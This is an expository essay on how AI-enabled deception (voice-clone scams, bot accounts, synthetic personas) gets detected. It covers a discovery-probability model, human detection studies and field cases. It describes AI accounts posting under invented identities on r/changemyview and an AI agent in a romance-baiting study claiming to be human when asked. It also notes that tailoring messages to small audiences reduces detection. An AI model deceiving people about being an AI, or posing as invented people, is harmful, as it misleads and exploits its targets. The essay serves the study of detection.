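# Who Uncovers AI-Enabled Deception: Targets, Bystanders, Journalists, Researchers and Platforms

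## How a deception comes to light, and why known cases mislead

AI-enabled deception is the use of artificial intelligence to mislead people about who is addressing them, what is true, or what somebody wants from them. It includes fraud with machine-written messages or cloned voices, influence operations (attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them), and synthetic personas (invented people presented as real with AI-made text, images, voice or video). More recently, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have misled people without anybody telling them to. Some of these deceptions come to light because the target gets suspicious, and others because of a relative, a journalist, a researcher, a bank or a former employee. A good many presumably never come to light.

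An invented example shows how little evidence each of these people has. Ruth, who is 71, gets a message from an account with her grandson's name and photograph, then a voice note in what sounds like his voice, asking for $2,000 by tonight. She has the message and the voice note, and she has heard her grandson talk all his life. Her daughter, reading over her shoulder, knows that he is at work and has his real number. The bank has only its own records, which show a customer who rarely moves money setting up a payment to an account opened last week. Staff at the messaging company may be unable to read the message if the app encrypts it, but their logs show that the sending account is two days old and has written to 400 strangers. The company whose software made the voice has a record that somebody uploaded a short recording and typed a sentence about a hospital bill, but it doesn't know where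 the audio went next.

Ruth is the *target*, the person or organisation a deception is aimed at, whether or not it succeeds. She becomes a *victim* only if she believes the message and suffers harm. Her daughter is a *bystander*, someone who comes across a deception aimed at others and has no duty to look for it. The messaging app is the *platform*, the service on which the deception reaches people. A social network or a code-hosting site can also be a platform. The voice company is the *model provider*, which supplies the AI model. The *operator* is whoever runs the account, or whoever runs the AI agent if an agent does the deceiving. An *insider* works or has worked for the organisation responsible for the deception or for the AI system, like a clerk in the scam's call centre or an engineer at the voice company. The bank fits none of these labels neatly, and it isn't a bystander because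 looking for fraud is part of its business.

### From suspicion to disclosure

Discovery usually starts with suspicion, followed by checking, reporting, triage, attribution and then public disclosure. Ruth gets suspicious of a message from her grandson because it is in full sentences, which he never writes. Her daughter checks by ringing him. Reporting means telling somebody who can act, such as the bank or the platform. An *incident report* is an account of harm or near-harm from an AI system, sent to a body that can act on it or learn from it. *Whistleblowing* is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger in their own organisation.

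*Triage* is the tedious but important work of sorting incoming reports by credibility and urgency. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes it at a large company where some 21,000 employees had a button for reporting suspicious email. Over 15 months the employees reported 7,191 messages that were not part of the researchers' own exercise. Nearly half of these, 3,531, were harmless, and another 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. An automatic filter did most of the sorting and left 689 decisions to human administrators.

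*Attribution*, establishing who or what was behind a deception, is separate from noticing it. In a 2022 Carnegie Endowment collection on investigating influence operations, the analyst Elise Thomas points out that a large bot campaign may give an investigator plenty to map but few ways to find out who runs it. An investigator who has identified the leading accounts may still be unable to tell who operates them. Public disclosure comes last, and many discoveries never get that far. Ruth's bank, for example, may block the payment and tell nobody.

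Different people can complete different steps. Here the daughter checks, Ruth reports, a bank clerk triages the report, the platform's investigators connect the account to its 400 other recipients, and a journalist may write about it months later. The *first finder* is the person or system whose signal started the investigation that exposed the deception. Here that is either Ruth or the daughter, though a newspaper would most likely credit the platform.

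### A simple model of discovery

Suppose that the same deception reaches N people. Each of them, independently of the others, notices something wrong with chance s. Someone who has noticed reports it with chance r, and somebody acts on the report with chance a. Any one person then sets off a discovery with chance s·r·a, and the chance that nobody does is (1 − s·r·a)^N. So:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − s·r·a)^N

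Discovery here means only that somebody acts on at least one report. Attribution and disclosure come later, and the model leaves them out.

If s = 0.05, r = 0.05 and a = 0.1, their product is 0.00025, or one in 4,000. These values are illustrative, and low because people detect fakes poorly and few victims report. With these values, a deception has about a 2.5% chance of discovery if it reaches 100 people, 50% if it reaches roughly 2,800, and about 92% if it reaches 10,000.

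Specialists in animal disease use the same arithmetic. Cameron, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance*, break the detection of foot-and-mouth disease into steps: the animals show signs, the farmer notices, the farmer calls a vet, the vet suspects the right disease and takes samples, and the laboratory gets a positive result. Multiplying the conditional probabilities of these steps gives the sensitivity for one herd, and the chance of catching at least one of n affected herds takes the form above. They conclude that the first outbreak is very hard to detect, and that detection comes fairly quickly only once the disease has spread, which may be too late for cheap control. Mass scams have the same problem, since some of the 10,000 will have paid before anybody acts.

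On this model, operators do better by keeping each audience small. Suppose an operator still wants to reach 10,000 people, but has a language model write 100 different stories and sends each to 100 people. The expected number of reports that somebody acts on is still 2.5, but each report exposes less. A successful report about the mass version can bring down the whole scheme, whereas one about a tailored story protects at most 100 people and leaves the other 99 stories running, unless an investigator can link them through a shared bank account or phone number. With tailored deceptions, much of the work therefore shifts from noticing a deception to linking related ones, which staff at platforms, banks and model providers are better placed to do than any single target.

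The illustrative values are far too low for a favourable setting. Lain and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 14,773 employees, who reported between 7.6% and 22% of them, depending on the kind of computer work they did. These rates are direct measurements of s × r, which was 0.25% in the example above. With a still at 0.1, a deception that reaches 100 people would have a 53% to 89% chance of discovery. But unlike Ruth, these employees had a reporting button in their email program and an employer who already ran phishing exercises.

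### Where independence fails

The formula treats each exposed person as an independent chance of discovery. In practice they all receive the same fake, which may fool nearly everyone, and their reports may all go to the same desk. The table keeps the average of s·r·a the same in every row except the last, where the reporting desk follows a different rule.

| Assumption | Reaches 100 people | Reaches 10,000 people |
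|---|---|---|
| Everyone independent, as above | 2.5% | 92% |
| Half of all fakes fool everybody; s = 0.1 for the rest | 2.4% | 50% |
| One triage decision settles all reports of the same deception | 2.2% | 10% |
| Staff always act after three reports, and never before | 0.2% | nearly 100% |

A large audience is therefore much weaker protection than the 92% suggests. If one clerk's judgement covers the whole batch, 25 reports are worth little more than one. The last row matters less for me-too schemes than for the design of a reporting desk. Waiting for several reports is a natural way to cope with a queue full of newsletters, but it misses almost every deception aimed at a small group.

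Bystanders also influence one another. *Mobilizing the bystanders* (Zhou and Ye, 2026) sets out the standard account, in which a witness has to notice an incident, interpret it as calling for help, take responsibility, decide how to help and then act. The presence of others can get in the way at each step. If everybody assumes that somebody else has reported the account, r falls as N grows. In the studies that Zhou and Ye tabulate, the presence of other users made people less willing to report harassment, but visible moderators and a norm of reporting made them more willing. Reviews of cyberbullying research also give a mixed picture. *Factors associated with bystander intervention in cyberbullying* (2026) cites an experiment in which people's intention to step in declined as the audience they imagined grew, whereas *Factors influencing negative cyber-bystander behavior* (2022) found studies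 that confirm the effect and others that contradict it. Most of this work concerns abuse in plain view. A bystander to a scam also has to work out that something is false, so even the direction of the effect may not carry over.

### Why the known cases mislead

Case files contain only the deceptions that somebody caught, and the model illustrates how large this selection bias could be. Suppose 100 mass deceptions reach 10,000 people each, and 10,000 tailored ones reach 100 people each, so that tailored deceptions outnumber mass ones by a hundred to one. Under the model's illustrative values, case files would contain about 92 mass deceptions and 247 tailored ones, a ratio of less than three to one.

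Estimating the model's values from known cases doesn't solve this. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a similar model of how conspiracies leak and estimated its parameters from known scandals. Grimes gives the formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). If each of N conspirators has a small chance p of giving the secret away in a unit of time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, rejects the argument and borrows an objection from David Coady that applies to any such estimate: nobody can work out what fraction of secrets get exposed, because nobody can count the ones that stayed secret. Hagen adds that secrecy often has to last only until the plan has worked, which for Ruth's scammer is one evening.

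The record also depends on who publishes. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, collected 629 public reports on targeted digital threats from commercial security firms. Only 82 of them (13%) discussed threats to civil society groups such as charities and activists, and 22 made those threats their main subject. The paper's explanation is that the reports advertise the firms' services, which charities can't afford. In a phishing campaign associated with APT28, a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence, civil society made up 21% of the targets, second only to governments, but only 15 of 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned such targets. *A tale of two cybers* acknowledges that independent researchers are biased too, towards civil society.

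A tally of who first discovered each deception, if drawn from published reports, will overcount security firms, platforms with a disclosure programme, journalists and academics, because they publish what they find, and undercount people like Ruth's daughter and the clerk who stops the payment, who don't.

Adjusting for audience size is not enough to correct the record either. Patrick Conlon, William Nuland and Kanishk Karan, writing about their work at Twitter in the Carnegie Endowment collection, observe that most public reporting on high-profile influence operations covers targeted, carefully curated campaigns. Strict standards of attribution often govern what investigators disclose, and political spam is easy to see but difficult to attribute. Investigators may therefore be least ready to write up the operations that the most people notice.

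Public incident collections filter cases further. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages a case must pass. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive and reach someone who reports it, and the database must pick up the report and count it as within scope. Recognition matters a great deal for scams, because a victim who mistakes a cloned voice for a skilled human mimic will report an ordinary fraud. The biases multiply across stages. If half the remaining cases passed each stage, fewer than 2% would reach the database.

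Known cases tend to be sudden, dramatic, in English and plainly about AI. The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections, had received 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of them, mostly news articles. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) warns that such data typically reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur. Even when a case is recorded, the account may not come from the person harmed. The 1,331 incidents behind *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) all involved children, but every account came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes a further bias towards large, English-speaking AI companies.

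### Which evidence escapes the bias

One documented case of a daughter uncovering a cloned voice proves that relatives can do it. Estimating how often they do requires knowing who was exposed to a deception before anyone noticed it. The main kinds of evidence differ a good deal in how much of this information they provide.

| Kind of evidence | Includes deceptions that nobody noticed? | What it still misses |
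|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Yes, because researchers supply the fakes | How people behave when nobody has told them to look |
| Trials on unwarned people | Yes, because researchers know who received what | Methods that real operators use and researchers don't |
| Surveys | No, but they can include unreported cases | People who never realised |
| Complaint records | No | Everyone who told no authority |
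| Threat reports, case reports and incident collections | No | Whatever nobody published |

Outside experiments, the best hope of estimating how much deception goes undetected is an event that forces scrutiny on people whether or not anyone suspects them. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients and so made frauds already under way more likely to be detected. They estimated that only one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times.

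The nearest equivalent for AI-enabled deception would be an audit of accounts or model transcripts chosen at random, without waiting for a complaint. Platforms and model providers hold these records. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered users' posts on X about AI systems scheming, concludes that the true rate is impossible to determine without developers' internal monitoring data. The figures companies already publish are a poor substitute because they depend on how much each company invests in detection, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cautions.

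## Laboratory tests: can people tell when they are asked to look?

In a laboratory test of deception, researchers mix fakes with real examples, tell people that some are fake, and ask them which ones. They have done this with voices, faces, videos, articles, chat partners and social media accounts.

Such a test measures the share of fakes that people catch and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real items they wrongly call fake. Papers often combine the two into accuracy, the share of all answers that were right, but this can hide how often people make each kind of error. If half the items are fake, someone who calls everything fake catches every fake but scores 50%, the same as someone tossing a coin would score on average.

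### Voices

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes the largest listening test to date, a game on a public website. In each round, the player hears one English clip, which is equally likely to be real or fake. The player can replay it, answers "real" or "fake", and then sees the right answer. In total, 1,768 people gave 35,532 judgements on real recordings and on fakes from 138 speech systems. They correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real recordings. In 2021, when 472 people played the same game with fakes from 13 older systems, the figures were 72.9% and 72.7%.

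Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech about as well as before, but have come to distrust real speech. The distrust is plain enough in the numbers. The first half of the conclusion is doubtful, because people who say "fake" more often ought to catch more fakes, and these players didn't. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in perception research, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to give one answer. It measures the ability as

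sensitivity = z(share of fakes caught) − z(share of real clips called fake)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area below it. Guessing gives zero. The published percentages work out at about 1.21 for 2021 and 0.92 for 2026. So on this measure listeners became more suspicious and also worse at telling real from fake, probably because the fakes improved, and the two changes happened to cancel in the share of fakes caught.

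Some of the change may come from the materials. At least one of the collections that supplied the real clips in 2026 dates from 2022, so the two groups of players did not judge the same recordings. The game also presents hard-to-spot fakes more often than easy ones.

The average covers very different systems. Players caught over 75% of fakes from an older family of speech models, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are presumably what a scammer would use. An automatic detector scored 94.5% overall. Players' accuracy improved slightly with practice, from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15. But they were shown the right answer after every clip, feedback that targets of a scam don't get.

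Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used one commercial service to clone 220 ordinary speakers. Their 300 listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Another 304 people judged whether pairs of clips came from the same person. They said yes about 80% of the time when a real voice was paired with its clone. When the clips came from two different but similar-sounding people, the typical listener said yes for only about 11% of pairs. A good clone can therefore pass both as a real voice and as a specific person's voice, such as a grandson's.

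### Video and images

The usual summary of this field, that people do no better than chance, comes largely from work like *As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. The 95% intervals all include 50%, which is why the paper describes performance as at chance level, but they are very wide, and the one for audio runs from 38% to 83%. Intervals this wide would also be expected if some fakes are easy to detect and others nearly impossible. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and also found that accuracy varies widely, and that the studies are hard to compare because they use different measures.

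Newer studies of images show how much accuracy depends on the choice of fakes. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, picked 120 difficult cases, and 165 users averaged 54% accuracy. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people on portraits from two leading generators of July 2025, and average accuracy was 85.2%. Neither result alone shows how well people detect AI-generated images in general.

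Kim and Kim also found that accuracy on phones fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 20 and 60. Their oldest participants were 69, slightly younger than Ruth. But age hardly mattered in the voice game, so older people who struggle to judge portraits may still do well with voices.

Video generators can now produce a whole scene from a written description. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Participants told real clips from generated ones with 62.5% accuracy. On average, they predicted their own scores almost exactly but overestimated their rank relative to others by about 13 percentile points. Those who were overconfident in their verdicts on individual clips were also more willing to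 share the clips. A bystander who shares a fake may therefore well have looked at it and felt sure of their verdict.

How a fake is made also affects how often people detect it. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 participants caught 79% of the clips a model had made by animating a still picture, but only 43% of those made from text alone. They correctly identified real clips 64% of the time, but real nature footage only 48% of the time.

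The distrust of real voices may not extend to pictures. Sarfraz and colleagues report a general bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic, but their averages imply that people answered "AI-generated" slightly less than half the time, in a test where exactly half the clips were. Xue and colleagues found no overall lean. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), 70% of one group and 89% of another said that when in doubt they would call an image AI-generated. Yet the same groups recognised about 80% of the real images and caught only 58% and 40% of the fakes, so in practice they leaned towards "real". Earlier studies mostly found that lean too, so finding no lean may itself indicate a change. The clear fall in trust over time, however, was found for voices, in a single pair of studies.

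### Text and conversation

People who often use chatbots for writing can be very good at recognising machine-written articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to judge whether articles of under 1,000 words were AI-written and explain their verdicts. The four who rarely or never used chatbots for writing were confident but did little better than guessing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles and mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI. The five who used chatbots for writing frequently caught 92.7%, with about 4% false alarms. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, even though the researchers had paraphrased or otherwise disguised some of them.

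Nine people is very few, though. One early participant did almost perfectly, and the researchers then looked for four more with a similar background. Even within this group, one reader caught only 17% of the articles by a newer model, o1-Pro, and none when its articles were written to sound human. Readers may also need several hundred words of text, and time to read them, to detect AI writing.

AI is harder to detect in conversation. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system side by side, then picked which was the person. Across 1,023 games, they picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to act as an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without this persona. Chatbot use had no consistent effect on how well people judged, which seems at odds with the result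 for articles. Judges most often made small talk, but those who did best said something bizarre or tried to override the AI's instructions. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a smaller test in Finnish, where the language was expected to make imitation harder. It didn't help judges much, with 17 final verdicts right and 16 wrong in 36 games.

Text has become harder to judge as models have improved. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tested over 3,800 people on pairs of short answers, one human and one from a GPT model. When the task was to pick the AI's answer, sensitivity fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5. When it was to pick the human's, sensitivity fell from 1.10 to 0.27, barely above guessing. People were missing clues that were still in the text, since a simple statistical model using features such as typing errors, punctuation and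 length could separate GPT-5's answers from human ones 92.5% of the time.

AI was less convincing in spoken conversation. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgements of recorded dialogues by September 2025. Listeners took the nine speech systems for human in only 7% to 31% of cases. The systems made sense but had flat rhythm and little emotion. Newer ones may well do better. Listeners who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least, so familiarity did seem to help in this medium.

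### Targets and onlookers

Most of these tests cast people as onlookers, judging material that was not addressed to them. A target can also reply, ask questions and watch what happens, and some evidence suggests that this helps. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people who had talked to a witness correctly judged whether it was human or AI 64.8% of the time, compared with 48.6% for students who only read the transcripts. The two groups came from different populations, so taking part may not explain the whole gap.

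An experiment with social bots had a similar result. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed five days on a purpose-built social network with 305 accounts, 80 of them bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread a political message while evading an automatic detector. Of the 225 recruits, 86 took an active part, and each day they named the accounts they suspected. Nobody told them whether they were right, and they did not improve over the five days.

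Participants who directed more of their likes and follows at bots made more accurate reports and found a larger share of the bots. Receiving likes from bots was also associated with better detection, but having bots as followers was not. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that a like gives people a reason to look at the account behind it. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational because participants were not assigned to interact with bots. Somebody who interacts mostly with bots also has more bots to report.

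If contact does help, then a target who has exchanged twenty messages with a fake account has better evidence than a stranger who sees one post, and reporting desks should welcome reports from targets. But the target must first become suspicious, and in this experiment nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. The automatic detectors flagged too many accounts, while people never looked at most of them. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

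### What a suspicion is worth

In most of these tests, about half the items are fake. In ordinary life, most calls are from whoever they seem to be from, so even if people were as accurate as they are in the tests, more of their suspicions would be wrong.

If 1 call in 100 is fake, and people judge calls as well as players in the voice game judged clips, listeners would suspect 71 of the 100 fakes in every 10,000 calls. They would also suspect 35.9% of the 9,900 real calls, or about 3,554. Of the 3,625 suspicions in total, 71, or 2%, would be right. In the game, where half the clips were fake, the same accuracy made two out of three suspicions right.

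Better judges help, but less than one might hope. The table applies the same assumption, one fake in 100, to the other results.

| Test | Fakes caught | Real items suspected | Suspicions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices, Müller and Choong | 71% | 36% | 2.0% |
| Voice clones, Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 33% | 1.8% |
| Video, Sarfraz and colleagues (average of three methods) | 57% | 36% | 1.6% |
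| Everyday images, *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | 58% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Articles, rare chatbot users, Russell and colleagues | 57% | 52% | 1.1% |
| Articles, frequent chatbot users, same study | 93% | 4% | 19% |

Even the expert readers would be wrong four times out of five. They do better than the others mainly because they raise fewer false alarms, and campaigns that teach people to be suspicious can increase false alarms. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), advice on how to spot fake faces led people to label more images fake, so they caught more fakes but also mislabeled more real photographs.

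Independent verdicts from several listeners are better evidence that a call is fake than a verdict from one. The odds that a call is fake start at 1 to 99, and each independent verdict of "fake" multiplies them by 0.712/0.359, or about 1.98. After n such verdicts the odds are 1.98ⁿ to 99, so it takes seven to make the call more likely fake than real.

| Listeners, all saying "fake" | Chance that the call is fake | Share of fakes that get this verdict |
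|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 71% |
| 2 | 4% | 51% |
| 4 | 14% | 26% |
| 7 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 90% | 3% |

If seven independent listeners all judge the call fake, it is slightly more likely to be fake than real. But a desk that waits for all seven to agree misses 91% of the fakes, as the last column shows.

A majority or average is less wasteful than a unanimous vote. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, had 200 people rate face-swapped and genuine videos, with about six ratings for each video. Individuals were right 74% of the time on one set and 78% on the other. Averaging the ratings, giving more weight to the better judges, raised this to 89% and 93%. Even so, if 1 video in 100 were fake, only about one in nine accusations would be correct from a panel that was right 93% of the time on both real and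 fake videos.

All of this assumes that people err independently, and the bot experiment gives a rough check. An account with one report had a 47% chance of being a bot, one with two reports 63%, and one with four 86%, though these figures come from 30, 19 and 7 accounts. Each further report nearly doubled the odds, which is close to the factor for the voices. When La Gatta and colleagues flagged every account with at least three reports, 67% of the flags were right, but when they required at least five, only 61% were. Apparently some real people look like bots to everybody, so requiring more reports doesn't prevent those mistakes.

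A 2% hit rate is a much smaller problem for Ruth than for a reporting desk. If she is wrong, she has only made an unnecessary phone call to her grandson. The desk would receive about fifty mistaken suspicions for every correct one. Staff in the company phishing trial already needed a filter to cope, even though only about half of the messages reported to them were harmless. A suspicion that somebody has checked is therefore far more useful to a desk than an unchecked one.

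### How far the test resembles a real deception

Participants in these tests know that fakes are present. Often they hear or see one item at a time, with nothing else to do, and a mistake costs them at most a few dollars. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) argues that studying voices in isolation from everyday cues leads researchers to overestimate how well people detect fakes. That seems right on the whole, but not every condition missing from the tests leads to an overestimate.

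Distraction may impair detection less than one would expect. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people a light memory task while they listened to cloned newsreaders. The task did not generally hurt their judgement, and news footage alongside the voice even improved it. But a light memory task is a poor test of how people judge a voice telling them that their grandson is in hospital.

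Laboratory tests probably understate people's ability to spot fakes because they leave out context. Someone who doesn't know the speaker has only the sound to go on, while Ruth also knows how her grandson writes and what he would ask for. It is unclear whether knowing someone helps people judge the voice itself. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) found that people rejected only 9.6% of genuine clips of familiar people, so familiarity may protect against false alarms. But Gohsen and colleagues cite a study in which participants recognised the clone of a professor they knew only 37% of the time.

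Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built an AI imitation of one researcher from ten years of the researcher's private messages. Then 20 friends and colleagues each chatted with the researcher and the imitation. They picked the real person 13 times, which could be luck with so few rounds. Ruth is free to ask personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as what somebody got for a birthday, but the rules of the game barred these because they would have made it too easy.

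Context also changes the odds that a call is fake before anyone listens to it. One call in 100 may be fake, but the share is surely much higher among urgent requests for $2,000 from an unfamiliar account. If half of those were fake, Ruth's suspicions would be right two times out of three, as in the game, even if she were judging by ear alone.

Laboratory tests ask people to judge whether something is fake, and that prompt is the hardest condition to correct for. The model of discovery assumed a 5% chance that a person notices something wrong, whereas the voice players caught 71% of fakes. Both figures can be right if only about 7 people in 100 stop to wonder whether a voice is real. A laboratory test cannot measure that share because it asks everyone to judge. Nobody prompted the Reddit users whom researchers covertly exposed to AI-written comments, or the people who look up accounts in bot-checking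 tools, to question what they saw.

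## People who were not warned: field trials and traces of suspicion

To find out how often people become suspicious without prompting, researchers need either a trial whose participants don't know what it is testing or a record of what people did on their own. The Reddit experiment is the best-known trial of this kind, and its team also drew the boldest conclusion, that nobody noticed.

### AI accounts on r/changemyview

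r/changemyview is a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view shifts awards the commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich ran accounts there that posted comments written by language models. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the team asked neither the moderators nor the users. Over about four months the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

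According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), the system generated sixteen candidate replies to each post, used a language model to rank them in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies came from general-purpose models, and others from a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas. In a third version, the models also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. The researchers who ran the system said they read every comment before it was posted.

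Many of the comments claimed an invented identity or experience. One account posed as a man who had survived statutory rape as a boy, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments in the archive that the moderators released and found such claims in 42.9% of them.

The team's draft gave success rates of 17% for the generic version and 18% for the personalised one, against about 3% for human commenters. These rates presumably leave out many of the comments, since 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is about 8%. Still, there were more than a hundred cases in which someone read an AI's argument closely enough to credit it with changing their mind.

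The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company hadn't known either, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The case has no first finder in the usual sense, because the researchers disclosed the experiment themselves. A scammer or a foreign government would not have done so, and their operation might have stayed secret.

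Users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, according to the draft, as quoted by the news site iAfrica. The researchers suggested that networks of AI accounts could therefore blend into online communities. Users may well have raised no concerns in public, but that is poor evidence of what they thought, because the forum's rules seem to have discouraged them from voicing such suspicions.

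In its announcement, *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team told readers who wondered how to discuss fake AI accounts without violating Rule 3 that the rule did not cover the accounts named in the post. The need for this assurance suggests that the rule normally barred users from publicly accusing accounts of being AI. A suspicious user who followed the rules would have reported the account privately to the moderators, and the researchers had no obvious way of seeing such reports.

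At least one user did suspect something. In O'Keefe's podcast interview, *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*, Logan MacGregor, then an ordinary member, recalls that one of the accounts kept turning up in threads where he was active. He thought it was part of a foreign government's disinformation campaign, but the comments didn't fit that explanation. He says he clearly identified the account as a bot and feels bad about not reporting it. He later became a moderator, partly because the existing team had more reports than it could handle, and he doubts they would have had time to act on a report from him.

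MacGregor told this story after the disclosure, so he may remember being surer than he was. But it is a good example of suspicion that left no public trace. He noticed the account, guessed wrongly who was behind it, and told nobody.

Reddit's own filters shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts within two weeks of launch, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. A shadow-banned account can still read the forum, but nobody else sees its posts. The number comes from the researchers, and Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, mention some confusion about the order of events, but they also quote Lee as saying that Reddit detected many of the accounts.

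The filters hid 62% of the accounts before most users had a chance to judge them, so the claim that nobody complained applies mainly to the 13 that got through. Those 13 were also easy to miss, because together they posted around 15 comments a day on a forum that averages about 7,000, and they rarely commented twice in the same thread.

Neither Ho nor Alpert and Adams explain how Reddit detected the 21 accounts. Their behaviour may have revealed them, rather than what they wrote. Reddit hid the accounts but, according to Lee, did not realise that they belonged to a single operation.

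### A week of chatting with an AI

A scammer may talk to a target for weeks, which ought to give the target many more chances to notice something wrong than someone reading a single comment would have. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* for romance-baiting, a scam in which the operator builds an emotional bond with the target and then steers them into a fake investment.

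The participants thought the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person from the university who had received six hours of training. The other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. The agent's software split its replies into short bursts, added typos and delays, and kept the agent offline overnight. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

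Participants trusted the AI more than the human (p = 0.007 on the overall score) and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) installed the AI's app and about four (18%) installed the human's. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so the choice of app could explain some of the gap. The human partners were also novices, and a practised scammer might have done better.

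Some participants briefly suspected that their partner was a machine, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly everyone who expressed doubt eventually decided that the partner was human. When one participant asked whether it was using AI to answer, the agent replied that it was typing in between work projects, and the participant believed it. When the agent forgot somebody's name or introduced itself a second time, it said it had a bad memory, and people accepted that too.

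Asking a suspected AI whether it is one doesn't work if it has been instructed to lie. Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial models the agent's instructions and asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times per question. None of the models ever identified itself as an AI. Calling the grandson's real number, as Ruth's daughter did, is a better check because it doesn't depend on the suspect's answer.

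After the week, the researchers told participants that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, meaning that participants reinterpreted oddities they had explained away at the time. Hindsight bias alone can't explain why so many participants chose correctly, though I would expect it to make the answer feel obvious.

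Nobody had told the participants which partner it was, and 22 people guessing by coin toss would do that well about once in 16,500 tries, so they must have picked up real differences during the week.

Participants could compare the AI with a human partner, which made the question easier than it would be for a target with only one new friend. Still, the result fits the laboratory tests, where people catch many fakes once asked to look. These participants had the evidence for days but hardly used it until somebody told them there was an AI to find.

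Moderation software did not help either. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used tools on 250 machine-written romance-baiting conversations, and none flagged a conversation for a valid reason. One tool flagged a friendly remark about somebody's awkwardness as harassment. Messages at this stage of the scam are friendly, so a filter has little to catch in any one of them. The target has the best evidence but is becoming fond of the operator, and so may be less likely to suspect a scam.

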